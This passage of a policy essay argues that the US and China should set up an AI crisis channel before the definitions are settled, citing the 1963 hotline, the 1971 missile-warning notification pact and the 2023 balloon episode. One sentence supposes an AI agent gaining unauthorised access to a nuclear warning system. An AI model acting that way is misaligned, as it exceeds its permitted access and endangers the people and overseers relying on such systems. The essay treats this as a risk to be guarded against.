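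Cold War experience supports starting without full definitions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Putin about cyber interference in the US election, a problem the 1963 negotiators could hardly have defined. War on the Rocks treats the new AI channel as a similar confidence-building measure, with no means of verification or enforcement.

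A duty to notify must be defined more precisely than a hotline, but the definition need not mention AI. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not specify the cause of interference, so it would cover a hacker, a faulty program or an AI agent. China is not a party, but a Chinese-American version could start with the same events and later add unauthorised access by an AI agent.

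I would therefore set up the channel before the definitions are finished. A vague threshold may lead to unnecessary or missed calls, but officials can correct it with experience. But a promise to keep AI out of a nuclear system needs agreed definitions first, because a government could sincerely believe it had complied while its rival believed it had not.

Clear definitions would not ensure that officials answer calls during a crisis. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An AI incident in a warning network could require an answer within minutes. Both governments would need to let duty officers confirm that they had received an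 alert and share basic facts before their leaders decided what to say. Regular test calls, like those on the Washington-Moscow hotline, would show whether the officers were doing so.
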